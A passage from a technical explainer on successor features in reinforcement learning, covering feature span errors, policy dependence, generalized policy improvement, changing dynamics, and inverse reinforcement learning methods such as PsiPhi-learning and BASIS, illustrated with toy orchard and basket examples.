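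The scores don't isolate the error due to the span, because an agent with good features can still learn poor successor features or a poor policy. All the environments were also deterministic, and no method had more than 100 features. The maze is the clearest evidence that the span itself can cause failure, since the failure there follows from the algebra.

### Which features are best

Touati and colleagues had no precise explanation for why some features lead to better performance. Ollivier later derived one for agents that stay close to a reference policy. The penalty for departing from that policy is a temperature T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The results hold for large T, up to errors of order 1/T².

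The key quantity is the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the reference policy's actions in the same state. Let A be the true advantages under the reference policy and Â the agent's estimates, and let ‖·‖² be the mean square over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent's improvement over the reference policy, after subtracting the penalty, is approximately:

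(‖A‖² − ‖Â − A‖²) / (2T(1 − γ))

An error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally has no effect on this expression. Only errors in the relative values of actions affect it, so a reward can be far outside the span and still lead to good behaviour.

In the basket example, suppose the reference policy picks a basket at random. The true advantages are 1/2 for single fruits and −1/2 for the other baskets, so ‖A‖² is 0.25. With the weights (1/3, 1/3), the mean squared error is about 0.31, which is larger than ‖A‖², so the agent does slightly worse than if it had kept picking at random. The predicted reward of a single fruit equals the average prediction, so the agent takes single fruits about as often as before. It mainly shifts from empty baskets to double ones, which have the same true reward, and incurs the penalty for doing so.

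Ollivier then asked which features give the largest improvement when averaged over random rewards. He considered three kinds of reward: white noise, a single random goal, and a few random locations with positive or negative rewards. The same features are best for all three. They are the reward functions with the largest advantages relative to their own size.

The best features depend on how much the agent discounts the future. In a deterministic world with γ close to 1, they are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, where Δ is the Laplacian of the reference policy and the star denotes the adjoint, which corresponds to running the process backwards in time. These functions vary slowly across the world, so they preserve the large-scale pattern of rewards. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the best features instead distinguish between actions in the same state.

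The Laplacian features in the benchmark are eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ*, which generally differ from the best features. The two sets coincide if the process is reversible, meaning it looks the same forwards and backwards. A process is never reversible when the state includes speed, because stepping back to the previous state would require reversing the speed in a single action. Ollivier suggests that Laplacian features and forward-backward representations did well because they come closer to the best features than the benchmark's other methods do.

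*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* contains no algorithm for learning the best features, but in work on the zero-shot loss, Ollivier proposes algorithms that adjust the features to maximize average performance on random rewards. Ollivier warns that training on dense Gaussian rewards alone tends to produce narrow features, and suggests mixing several kinds of reward.

### Why the Bellman error can't rank features

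A natural way to compare feature sets would be to see how well the Q-values they produce satisfy the Bellman equation for typical tasks. Ollivier proves that this doesn't work. The estimate Q̂ = ψ·w satisfies the Bellman equation for the projected reward exactly, so its error in the equation for the true reward is:

Q̂ − γP^πQ̂ − r = φ·w − r

The error is the part of the reward outside the span, with its sign reversed. Suppose there are N state–action pairs and the reward is white noise, scaled so that each of the N independent directions contributes 1 to the mean square on average. Any d independent features account for d of these directions, so the average squared error is N − d, regardless of which d features are used. The same formula holds for random goals.

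On the ring, for example, one could replace the sine and cosine with two features that each mark a single state. The average Bellman error over random goals would stay the same, but the agent could find only the two marked states, whereas it could find every state with the sine and cosine.

The result is about the choice of φ. Bellman errors are still useful for learning ψ once φ is fixed. Ollivier points out that the usual learning algorithms use the Bellman error in every update but don't minimize its size.

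### Adding features

The basket reward becomes linear with one more feature, the number of apples times the number of pears. This product is 1 for the basket with both fruits and 0 for the others, so the weights (1, 1, −2) fit all four baskets exactly. The weights no longer depend on the mix of baskets in the data, as long as the data include every kind of basket with fruit. The weight on apples is now the reward for an apple on its own, and the −2 is the correction when a basket has both fruits.

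An extra feature helps only if it adds the right information. If the third feature is instead always 1, and all baskets are equally frequent, the best fit gives both fruits zero weight and predicts a reward of 1/2 for every basket.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda describe a general solution for features with finitely many values, which is to use one new feature for each possible combination of those values. In the basket example, each basket gets its own feature, and the weights (0, 1, 1, 0) are the rewards. The drawback is the number of combinations, which is more than a million for twenty yes-or-no properties.

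Their own method extends this idea to continuous features. Instead of the expected sum of future features, the agent learns how often to expect each feature vector:

ξ^π(s,a,φ) = Σ γᵗ P(φₜ = φ | s, a, π), summed over all future steps t

The Q-function is then the sum or integral of R(φ)ξ^π(s,a,φ) over all feature vectors φ, where R can be any function of the features.

Suppose one agent tosses a coin at every step to choose between an apple and a pear, while another tosses a coin to choose between an empty basket and one holding both fruits. With γ = 0.9, both expect a discounted total of five apples and five pears, so any weights on these features give the two policies the same value. Yet the first agent's single fruits are worth 10 in total, and the other agent's baskets are worth nothing. The function ξ distinguishes the policies because it counts each kind of basket separately.

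Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested the method in a version of the four-room world with objects of two colours and two shapes, where each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward. When a linear fit to the rewards was nearly exact, with a mean absolute error of 0.125, ordinary successor features did about as well as the new method. When the mean absolute error was 1.625, they earned less than half as much as the new method. In a driving simulation where the reward was highest at certain preferred distances from three markers, ordinary successor features did worse than plain Q-learning, which reuses nothing from earlier tasks.

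The researchers divided the range of each continuous feature into intervals. With 11 intervals per feature, as in one experiment, three features have 1,331 combinations and ten have about 26 billion. They avoided this growth by learning a separate ξ for each feature. That works only if the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature, so it would fail on the baskets, where the value of an apple depends on whether there is also a pear. Even the full method, which covers every combination, cannot represent a preference about something the features leave out, such as whether the fruit is ripe.

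### Encoding a task in stages

Another approach is to give up the linear encoding of tasks. Ollivier mentions recent work on auto-regressive features, in which the agent first computes a few coarse numbers about the reward and then uses them to choose finer features. On a ring with a thousand states, for example, the agent might learn from the coarse numbers that most of the reward lies near one point. It could then use finer features to describe the reward around that point, without needing features for the rest of the ring.

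Encoding rewards in stages lets a short vector describe many more of them, but it makes the vector harder to interpret. The same fine number can mean different things for rewards near the top and bottom of the ring. With linear weights, the weights for the sum of two rewards are the sum of their weights, even if neither reward is in the span. An encoding in stages generally loses this property, so one can't work out what an agent wants by adding up the encodings of simpler rewards.

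### Errors that remain

Di Ventura and colleagues measured how the different kinds of error change as the number of features grows. They used a grid world with four rooms and 104 cells, small enough to compute the optimal policies and successor features exactly. They grouped the cells into blocks, and each feature marked one block. The rewards were bell-shaped around a goal.

Smaller blocks gave more features and a closer fit to the reward, and one block per cell eliminated the reward error. But other errors grew. Agents with a fixed set of stored policies were less likely to have a suitable one, because the same few policies had to cover a larger space of tasks. Agents that used one model for all tasks estimated ψ less accurately. In this experiment, the errors added by widening the span mostly offset the better fit, so the total error stayed about the same.

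Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, remove the error in learning ψ almost entirely. Their features are eigenvectors of the transitions under a fixed reference policy. One step of that policy multiplies such a feature by its eigenvalue λ on average, so adding up all future steps gives:

ψ = φ + γλφ + γ²λ²φ + … = φ/(1 − γλ)

Each successor feature is its base feature times a constant, and only the reward weights are left to learn. On the ring, each step of a random walk multiplies the expected sine and cosine by cos(2π/n), so the estimated values have the same shape as the projected reward and peak at the goal.

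In one experiment, agents moved through a maze with 84 free cells and four actions, or 336 state–action pairs. The reference policy was a random walk, and the agents kept the 128 eigenvectors that vary most slowly. The goal alternated between two places. The agents recovered quickly after each switch, but their return levelled off slightly below the maximum.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues attribute the gap to three approximations: 128 eigenvectors can't represent every reward equally well, the formula is exact only for a symmetrized version of the random walk, and the agents were still learning the weights. They did not measure how much each contributed. They ruled out the reference policy as a cause, because choosing the best action by the random walk's exact values would have followed a shortest path from every cell.

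## Why successor features hold only for one policy

The successor features ψ of a policy π satisfy the Bellman equation ψ = φ + γP^πψ. P^π averages over next states, which depend on the world, and over next actions, which depend on the policy, so ψ can change when either the world or the policy does. This is why one policy's values are usually a weaker guide to what another policy could achieve than a random walk's values were in the maze that Côté-Gauthier and colleagues used.

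Let ψ belong to the policy π and ψ′ to a new policy π′. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives:

ψ′ − ψ = γ(P^π′ − P^π)ψ + γP^π′(ψ′ − ψ)

The first term on the right is the effect of acting differently at the next step, and the other term carries later effects back to earlier states. If the agent in the orchard world switches from apples to pears, the successor features of walking change by 0.9 × ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) = (−0.9, 0.9), even though the hall and the walk stay the same.

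A change in the policy and a change in the dynamics can have the same effect on ψ, so ψ alone can't show which of them changed. If the successor features of walking become (0.45, 0.45), the agent may have started tossing a coin in the orchard to choose between apples and pears. Or the path may now lead, with equal probability, to a grove with only apples or a grove with only pears.

Barreto and colleagues suggested that the split could have the advantage of letting an agent relearn only the relevant part when the rewards or the dynamics change. This is true if the policy stays the same, but new rewards usually require a new policy, and then ψ has to change too. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of the method's two main limitations: successor features quickly evaluate a given policy under new rewards, but they don't directly provide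 the best policy for those rewards.

### A mixed bag in the hall

Suppose the hall now also contains a mixed bag of cut fruit with the features (0.4, 0.4). Taking the bag ends the episode, so the agent has three ways to get fruit:

| Choice in the hall | ψ | Value with weights (2, 1) | Value with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk, then pick the apple | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| walk, then pick the pear | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
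| take the bag | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An agent with the weights (2, 1) walks and picks the apple. Suppose it has learned the successor features of this policy, and its weights then change to (1, 2). With the new weights, the old successor features give a value of 0.9 for the walk and 1.2 for the bag, so the agent takes the bag, although walking and picking the pear is worth 1.8.

The mistake comes from the prediction (0.9, 0), which is correct only if the agent picks an apple when it reaches the orchard. With the new weights, it would pick a pear. Picking a fruit ends the episode, so the successor features of the two picks don't depend on any later choice, and with those weights they still give the correct values of 1 for the apple and 2 for the pear.

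Someone who saw the agent take the bag, with a pear only a short walk away, could wrongly conclude that it prefers the bag to a pear. An observer who also assumed that the agent plans perfectly would conclude that it dislikes both fruits, when in fact it likes both. The bag contains 0.8 units of fruit in total, while walking yields 0.9 units of whichever fruit the agent prefers, so the bag can be strictly the best choice only if both weights are negative. With the weights (−1, −1), for example, the bag is worth −0.8 and the walk −0.9.

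### Combining stored policies

Generalized policy improvement picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy. This fixes the mistake if the agent has also stored a pear-picking policy. That policy's successor features for walking are (0, 0.9), which give walking a value of 1.8 with the new weights. The agent therefore walks, and in the orchard it picks the pear.

However, the agent may then follow a policy that it hasn't stored. Barreto and colleagues point out that the highest stored values generally aren't the value function of any single policy. If no stored policy is best in every state, the agent's new policy can do strictly better than all of them.

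A slightly longer version of the example shows how this affects the predictions. Suppose the agent starts on a porch, where its only action is to enter the hall, and its weights are (1, 2). It has stored two policies. Under the first, it walks to the orchard and picks an apple. Under the second, it takes the bag, but would pick a pear if it were in the orchard.

| Policy | ψ for entering the hall | Value |
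|---|---|---|
| stored: walk and pick an apple | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 |
| stored: take the bag | (0.36, 0.36) | 1.08 |
| combined: walk and pick a pear | (0, 0.81) | 1.62 |

In the hall, the bag-taking policy's successor features for walking are (0, 0.9), because that policy would pick a pear next. Walking is therefore worth 1.8, more than the bag, so the agent walks on and picks a pear. Neither stored prediction on the porch was right about which fruit the agent would get. The agent chose well, but its stored successor features would have misled anyone who read them as its expectations. To predict its own behaviour, the agent has to learn successor features for the combined policy.

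### Moving the goal in a grid

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that keeps a single ψ instead of a library of them. The agent moved through a 10-by-10 grid, slipped sideways 5% of the time, and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Each state–action pair had its own feature, so all the rewards were in the features' span. The researchers compared this agent with fitted Q-iteration, which learns the Q-function directly.

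At first, the start and the goal moved by only one cell every 400 episodes. The agent with successor features lost much less performance after each move than the other agent. It also did much better when it kept its old ψ than when it started afresh. The best route barely changed, so the old predictions were still nearly right.

Next, they moved the goal to a different corner every 100 episodes and started the agent in the opposite corner, at least 18 steps away. The agent with successor features took an average of 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for fitted Q-iteration. But the same ψ did not work for all four corners. After each move, both agents went back to choosing actions completely at random, then gradually reduced the share of random actions to 10%. The prediction error of ψ swung between very low and high values during training, which the researchers attribute partly to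 the agent having to relearn ψ for each goal.

Without this renewed exploration, with the share of random actions held at 30%, the agent learned to reach the first goal but hit the 200-step episode limit after the goal moved. It did well again only when a goal similar to the first one returned. An agent that runs out of time before reaching the goal also gets no reward to learn the new weights from, so an outdated ψ can keep the weights outdated too.

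Lehnert and colleagues use two small tasks to explain the problem. The tasks have the same transitions and differ only in the rewards for two of those transitions. The best policies for the two tasks choose different actions in one state. This also changes the successor features of an earlier state, even though both policies choose the same action there. In the same way, a different choice in the orchard changes the successor features of walking in the hall.

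They conclude that successor features are unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different optimal policies. That is fair for a single ψ, but they did not test generalized policy improvement with a library, which avoids the problem by storing a separate ψ for each policy.

In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, Yu and Lengyel (2026) measured how much the predictions change when agents that have learned to reach one goal in a four-room grid learn to reach another from the same starting point. The table of expected future visits changed drastically. To make it more stable, Yu and Lengyel let the agent choose among longer courses of action, such as going through a doorway into the next room, and built the table from these, since they often remain useful when the goal moves. The new table changed significantly less, and the agents adapted to the second goal in fewer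 episodes. The table still depends somewhat on the policy, because it depends on how the agent chooses among the longer courses of action.

Generalized policy improvement with ordinary features did about as well in their tests, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

### Descriptions that cover many policies

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018) proposes the kind of network described earlier, which outputs ψ(s,a,z) for the policy that is best for the weights z. For walking in the hall, an ideal network outputs (0.9, 0) if z is (2, 1) and (0, 0.9) if z is (1, 2). Di Ventura and colleagues note that an agent with new weights can therefore get the matching predictions without explicitly searching over policies.

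The same network then outputs vectors for many policies, but each vector still describes only one. The network covers only policies that are best for some weights z, and no z with positive entries corresponds to the agent that likes fruit but takes the mixed bag. Comparing predictions across policies also requires training the network to fit the whole vector ψ, not just the product ψ·z.

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. They use the successor features of one known policy, which chooses actions uniformly at random, to learn a model of the world. Each state gets a feature vector φ(s), and each action gets a matrix F_a such that ψ(s,a) = F_aφ(s). Let F̄ be the average of these matrices over all actions, and let M_a be the matrix that turns φ(s) into the expected features of the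 next state. The Bellman equation then becomes:

F_a = I + γF̄M_a, and therefore M_a = F̄⁻¹(F_a − I)/γ

The matrix M_a describes what the action does and no longer depends on the random policy. With a set of reward weights for each action, the model predicts the expected rewards of any sequence of actions. Lehnert and Littman prove that the same state features can represent the value of every policy that depends on the state only through φ(s), with an error that goes to zero as the model's one-step errors do. The features and the model therefore do not depend on the policy, but the agent must use them to work out a new policy for each task.

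One experiment compressed the 100 cells of a grid into 50 dimensions and reused the result in a second grid with different barriers and goals. Features that predicted rewards let the agent find a near-optimal route with less data than an agent that built a model from scratch. Features that predicted the best Q-values of the original task almost always led to a poor policy, because they grouped together some cells that needed different actions in the new task.

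Even the reward-predicting features depend on the world in which the agent learned them. Lehnert and Littman showed this with a simulated combination lock that had three dials, one of which was broken and turned at random. The learned features left out the broken dial. This helped when the winning combination changed and one of the other dials turned the opposite way. But when a different dial was broken and the left-out one mattered, the agent learned more slowly than it would have without these features.

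In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) collect the successor features of every possible policy into a set for each state, including policies that choose at random. In the orchard, this set is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In the hall, it is a triangle with corners at (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4). Given new weights, the agent looks for the point in the set that has the largest inner product with them. For weights (1, 2) in the hall, this point is (0, 0.9), so the agent walks and picks the pear.

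The set of successor features that policies can achieve from each state satisfies its own Bellman equation. For each action, the agent takes the next state's set, averaging over possible next states if there are several, discounts it, and adds the action's features. It then takes the union of the results for all actions and fills in the points between them, which correspond to choosing actions at random. Each point still belongs to a particular policy, but the set as a whole depends only on the features, the discount factor and the dynamics.

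The drawback is that an exact description of the sets can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Brantley and colleagues therefore stored only a limited number of boundary points. They tested the method in small worlds with known dynamics, such as an 18 by 18 grid. The remaining errors were larger when there were more features or when the agent could not observe the state exactly.

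A more compact description uses the fact that these sets are flat. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, prove that the discounted future visits under any policy are a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors, and that the same is true of successor features. The fixed vectors don't depend on the policy, which enters only through the weights of the sum, or coordinates. (These are separate from the reward weights.) In the hall, averaged over the policy's choice of action, the formula is:

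ψ(hall) = (0, 0.9) + c₁(0.9, −0.9) + c₂(0.4, −0.5)

c₁ is the probability that the agent ends up with an apple, and c₂ is the probability that it takes the bag. Both must be at least 0, and their sum can't exceed 1. With the reward weights (1, 2), the value is 1.8 − 0.9c₁ − 0.6c₂, so the agent does best by picking the pear, which makes c₁ and c₂ both 0.

Agarwal and colleagues learned approximate basis functions for four simulated environments, using recorded movements without rewards. Of the four methods they compared, theirs, with 128 dimensions, had the highest average score in each environment, though not the highest score on every task. They don't know how many dimensions a given environment needs.

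### When the world changes

All these descriptions still depend on the dynamics. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) states that stored successor features can be reused only if the dynamics stay the same and there is only one decision maker. From one agent's point of view, other agents' behaviour is part of the dynamics. If a rival starts to strip the pear tree, the stored prediction (0, 0.9) becomes wrong even though the agent's own policy and weights are unchanged.

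Training in several worlds at once doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent trains in two orchards that look the same from the hall. In one, the left path leads to apples and the right path to pears, and in the other the paths are swapped. If the agent can't tell the orchards apart, it learns to predict (0.45, 0.45) for both paths and seems indifferent between them whatever its weights are.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found this kind of averaging in forward-backward representations. When they trained one model on grids with different walls and doors, its policies were worse than the best ones in every grid, including those it had trained on. They then added a network that infers the current dynamics from a short recording of movements and passes the result to the model's predictions. The addition gave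 up to twice the return of the comparison methods, including in worlds not seen in training.

Nikulski and colleagues instead use their second set of weights, p, to express the probability of each transition as a weighted sum of known dynamics features. The agent learns a matrix τ for each policy and each set of reference dynamics q, and estimates the Q-value as pᵀτw. The reward weights w and the dynamics weights p can then both change without retraining.

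But τ still depends on the policy, and if p and q differ, the formula is exact only for the first transition. Suppose the walk to the orchard takes two steps and always succeeded under the reference dynamics. If each step now has a 50% chance of ending the episode with nothing, the expected discounted number of apples is 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.20. The formula applies the new probability only to the first step and gives 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.41. Because of this error, the bound that Nikulski and colleagues prove has an extra term. Any stored policy could determine the agent's choice, so the term is small only if all the stored dynamics are close to the new ones.

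They tested the method in a 3-by-4 grid, where the agent's moves sometimes slipped sideways and each step had a small cost. They trained it on four combinations of slipperiness and step cost, then tested it on many closely spaced combinations with the true weights supplied. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a universal successor features approximator trained on the same four combinations. A version trained with only one step cost had the largest errors in its Q-values but still chose the best action 91.3% of the time, since even quite inaccurate values can rank the actions correctly.

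### Reading changes during training

Because successor features depend on the policy, they can change during training even when the reward doesn't. Suppose an agent with fixed weights (2, 1) at first walks to the orchard and picks fruit at random. The successor features of walking are then (0.45, 0.45), and the value is 1.35. After training, the agent always picks the apple, so the successor features are (0.9, 0) and the value is 1.8. If φ and w are fixed, so is the reward, and a change in ψ is a change in expected behaviour (assuming the world has stayed the same). The change in this example therefore doesn't mean that the agent has come to like apples more.

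If a network estimates ψ, some of the change may also come from the estimate becoming more accurate. One can check this by comparing the predictions with the fruit the agent picks. For example, a prediction of (0.9, 0) in the early phase would be wrong, because half the fruit the agent picks then is pears.

Often the features change as well. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, points out that a new policy leads to different trajectories, while new features describe those trajectories differently. Both happen in this example:

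| Stage of training | Features count | w | ψ of walking | Reward for an apple | Reward for a pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | apples and pears | (2, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) | 2 | 1 |
| late | fruit and pears | (2, −1) | (0.9, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The weight on pears became negative only because the basis changed. Running both versions of the agent's reward model, φ·w, on the same events can show this. If the rewards agree, the change in the weights is not a change in what the agent values, at least for those events. If the late features are a linear mixture Aφ of the early ones, the predictions can be compared too. Multiplying the early successor features by A gives (0.9, 0.45) in the late basis. The remaining change, from (0.9, 0.45) to (0.9, 0), is due to the new policy, under which the agent collects as much fruit as before but no pears.

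Weights can also drift when the reward and features are fixed, if the reward is outside the features' span. The best-fitting weights then depend on the data, and during training the agent's policy determines which data it collects. In the earlier example where only baskets with exactly one fruit were valuable, if an agent learned to avoid baskets with two fruits, the fitted weights could rise from (1/3, 1/3) to (1, 1). The agent could then appear to value fruit three times as much. Fitting the weights to the same data at each stage of training would prevent this.

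When the reward changes, an agent's behaviour may take time to adjust. The agent in the hall took apples when its weights were (2, 1). After the weights change to (1, 2), it takes the mixed bag until it has relearned ψ, and then it takes pears. The mixed bag is not the best choice under either set of weights.

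## Inferring another agent's preferences from its behaviour

An observer usually sees only an agent's states and actions, not its rewards or Q-values. Inferring the rewards from these is called inverse reinforcement learning. Two methods do this with successor features, fitting a vector of reward weights for each observed agent. These weights depend on the basis, as weights fitted to known values do. Behaviour adds a further ambiguity because it shows only how the available actions compare with one another.

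### From recorded actions to weights

PsiPhi-learning, the method that Filos and colleagues developed, starts from recordings of several agents in the same world. The observer knows which agent made each recording but not what it was trying to do. For each agent k, it uses the same partly random model of choice as before, called the softmax model:

π_k(a|s) = exp(ψ_k(s,a)·w_k) / Σ exp(ψ_k(s,b)·w_k), summed over all actions b

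Each agent has its own successor features ψ_k and weights w_k, but all agents share the base features φ. Training alternates between two losses.

The behavioural cloning loss is the average of −log π_k(a|s) over the recorded actions, so it is small when the model gives a high probability to what the agents did. Training adjusts ψ_k and w_k to reduce this loss. If an agent in the orchard picked the apple 73 times out of 100, the loss is lowest when the apple's value exceeds the pear's by log(73/27), or about 1.

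The inverse temporal-difference loss then looks for base features that fit these successor features:

‖ψ_k(s,a) − φ(s,a) − γψ̄_k(s′,a′)‖

This resembles the vector loss described earlier, with s′ and a′ as the next recorded state and action. Unlike that loss, it mainly adjusts φ to match ψ_k, though it also adjusts ψ_k. After training, the inferred reward of agent k is φ(s,a)·w_k.

Filos and colleagues point out that, with one demonstrator, one can set w to 1 and let φ be the reward. The weights become useful only when the same φ has to account for several agents.

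The researchers also penalize the sum of the absolute values of the entries in each w_k, to encourage features that represent separate things. The penalty made the method less sensitive to the number of features but had little effect on performance.

### Why adding 5 to both fruits changes nothing

Suppose the values of picking the apple and the pear both rise by 5, to 7 and 6. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the probability formula by exp(5), which cancels, so the agent still picks the apple 73% of the time.

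The same is true in every state. The ratio of two actions' probabilities fixes the difference between their values, but one number per state, F(s), remains free. Running the Bellman equation backwards from Q(s,a) + F(s) gives the reward

r(s,a) + F(s) − γE[F(s′)]

Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping, and F is the potential. In the orchard world, F can be 5 or −5 in the orchard and 0 in the hall:

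| | Original reward | Potential of 5 | Potential of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| pick apple | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| pick pear | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| chance of picking the apple | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The middle column describes an agent that loves fruit and hates walking, and the last column describes one that loves walking and hates fruit. An observer could not tell these agents apart by watching them in this environment, no matter for how long.

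Filos and colleagues concede this in their Theorem 1. They suppose that the demonstrator's choices follow the exponential of its Q-values divided by a temperature ν, where a higher ν means more random behaviour. The lowest cloning loss then gives the correct Q-values divided by ν, plus some F(s). Matching the reward to these values gives

inferred reward = r(s,a)/ν + F(s) − γF(s′)

The proof sets the second loss to zero. The loss can't be zero for an agent that sometimes picks apples and sometimes pears, because the value of its next action varies, but averaging over next actions gives the same formula. The theorem also implies that an agent trained on the inferred reward would learn to do what is best under the true one, because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

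With several demonstrators, the proof allows a different potential F_k for each. Two agents with identical preferences could therefore get different weights if the shared features can express the difference between their potentials.

### What the experiments measured

To test how well the method recovers rewards, Filos and colleagues trained a new agent on the inferred reward and measured its return under the true reward. They divided this by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents did equally well. The method scored 0.92 in a simulation of cars on a roundabout, 0.77 in a grid with coloured coins, and 0.35 in FruitBot, a video game in which the agent sees only the screen. An older method that also infers a reward scored 0.77, 0.73 and 0.31. Methods that copy the demonstrators without inferring a reward did worse on the first two tests and about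 equally well on the third.

These scores measure whether the inferred reward leads to good behaviour, which is what the theorem guarantees, but not whether the reward itself is right. All three rewards in the table above would score 1 for an agent that learned the best policy.

The evidence about the learned features is more direct, but it is visual and comes from one environment. In the coin grid, the researchers plotted the values of four learned features on every square. The first was most active on red coins, the second on green and the third on yellow, so weighted sums of them could express any reward for stepping on coloured squares. The fourth feature also responded to yellow. If it is close to a copy of the third, neither feature's weight can be interpreted without the other's.

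The FruitBot experiment used 64 features but only three demonstrators. One collected fruit and other objects, one collected the other objects and avoided fruit, and one acted at random. Three weight vectors can't determine 64 features, even up to a change of basis. The learner also received its own rewards, and the method adds a loss that trains φ to predict them. This ties the features to some real rewards, but it doesn't measure the potentials in the other agents' rewards.

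In the roundabout simulation, behavioural cloning alone predicted slightly more than 80% of other agents' actions in new recordings, as did PsiPhi-learning without any rewards. When the learner also practised its own tasks, the figure rose to about 95%. This accuracy is compatible with any potential, because the potential doesn't affect the predicted actions.

### The direction and length of inferred weights

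Filos and colleagues propose that the direction of w_k shows the agent's goal and that its length can capture how greedily the agent pursues it. This is partly right for agents that share features. A change of basis preserves whether two agents' weights are equal or proportional, but not single entries or the angles between different directions. The same is true of one agent's weights at different times. If two agents have weights (2,1) and (4,2), the ratio between them is also preserved, because rescaling φ would affect both agents alike.

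The absolute length of a weight vector still depends on the scale of φ, and the sparsity penalty acts on this length. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing all the weights by 10 leaves every predicted action unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth. If the other losses are fit exactly, they do not limit this rescaling. In practice, the lengths will depend on details such as when training stops.

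The ratio of two lengths has more than one explanation. Behaviour reveals only r/ν, so an agent that wants fruit twice as much as another looks the same as one that wants it equally but chooses half as randomly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) takes a third explanation from economics. Economists often assume that people always choose the option they like best, but that how much they like each option varies from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. If these variations follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of an agent that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. An agent that picks the apple 73% of the time may therefore have fixed preferences and choose somewhat randomly, or it may always pick what it likes best at that moment while its preferences vary.

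Potential shaping is a bigger problem for inferring the direction of the weight vector. Suppose the observer knows that the features count apples and pears and that walking has the features (0,0). The weights (2,1), (7,6) and (−3,−4) all predict that the agent picks the apple 73% of the time, because only the difference between the two weights matters. Yet (2,1) and (−3,−4) point in nearly opposite directions. The agent can't leave without fruit, so it may like apples or just dislike them less than pears.

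The sparsity penalty doesn't select the true weights either. With these features, the true weights (2,1) have a penalty of 3, while (1,0) and (0,−1) fit the choices equally well with a penalty of 1. The first of these alternatives describes an agent that likes apples and is indifferent to pears, and the second describes one that is indifferent to apples and dislikes pears.

### Learning the features from rewards first

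Some of these problems come from learning the features and the weights from behaviour at the same time. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) separates the two steps. Its method, BASIS, first trains an agent on several tasks with observed rewards. It trains φ and a per-task weight vector to predict the rewards, and trains ψ to predict the future sum of φ, with φ held fixed.

The agent then watches a demonstrator whose reward is unknown. It keeps φ and starts with the pre-trained ψ and the average of the pre-training weights, then adjusts ψ and the new weights using the cloning loss and a temporal-difference loss. The temporal-difference loss is needed because the demonstrator's policy may differ from every policy the agent has practised, so the pre-trained ψ's predictions can be wrong.

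In one test, the agent learned to pick red, orange or green fruit in three separate tasks. The demonstrator then showed an 80% preference for red fruit, a 20% preference for orange and none for green. The other tests used simulated driving on a highway and a roundabout, where the reward depended on speed, lane and distance from the car in front. The demonstrator combined these preferences in a way the pre-training tasks had not.

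Abdulhai and colleagues state that BASIS is up to ten times more accurate at recovering the demonstrator's reward than the best methods pre-trained with inverse reinforcement learning. Their measure of accuracy is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true rewards:

(φ(s,a)·w − r)²

This is a stricter test than the one for PsiPhi-learning, because it also penalizes a wrong scale or potential. The paper presents the errors as curves and doesn't give the numbers behind the tenfold figure. If that figure refers to squared errors, the typical error was about three times smaller, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. The researchers built the comparison method from their own network and losses, because they judged that earlier methods of this kind wouldn't work in these environments.

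BASIS also had the advantage of pre-training on real rewards, whereas the comparison methods had to infer everything from behaviour. Behaviour can't reveal the potential, so some of the difference in reward error reflects the information each method received. The result is no less useful to engineers, who can often provide practice tasks more easily than demonstrations.

Other results, which don't depend on this error, support the method. In the fruit test, BASIS came closer to the demonstrator's return than the other methods, and surpassed their final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. Even after 10,000 demonstrations, though, its return was 15 below the demonstrator's 40. On the highway, it kept to the preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, the method by Garg and colleagues. Removing either the pre-training or the successor features made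 the results worse.

The researchers say the main limitation is that someone has to design pre-training tasks relevant to the demonstrator. A reward for mostly red and some orange fruit is a mixture of rewards the agent had already learned to predict. None of the tests included a demonstrator that cared about something absent from pre-training, such as the length of its route. In the highway test, letting φ change while the agent watched the demonstrator made little difference, which suggests the features were already adequate for that task.

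The number of tasks also limits what the weights mean. BASIS used 64 features in every test, but only three pre-training tasks for the fruit test and ten for the driving test, so the reward loss constrained φ along only three or ten directions. As long as the demonstrator's weights are a mixture of the pre-training weights, the predicted rewards should be sound. If training moves them outside those directions, the predictions use parts of φ that were not fitted to any reward.

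### What can fix the potential

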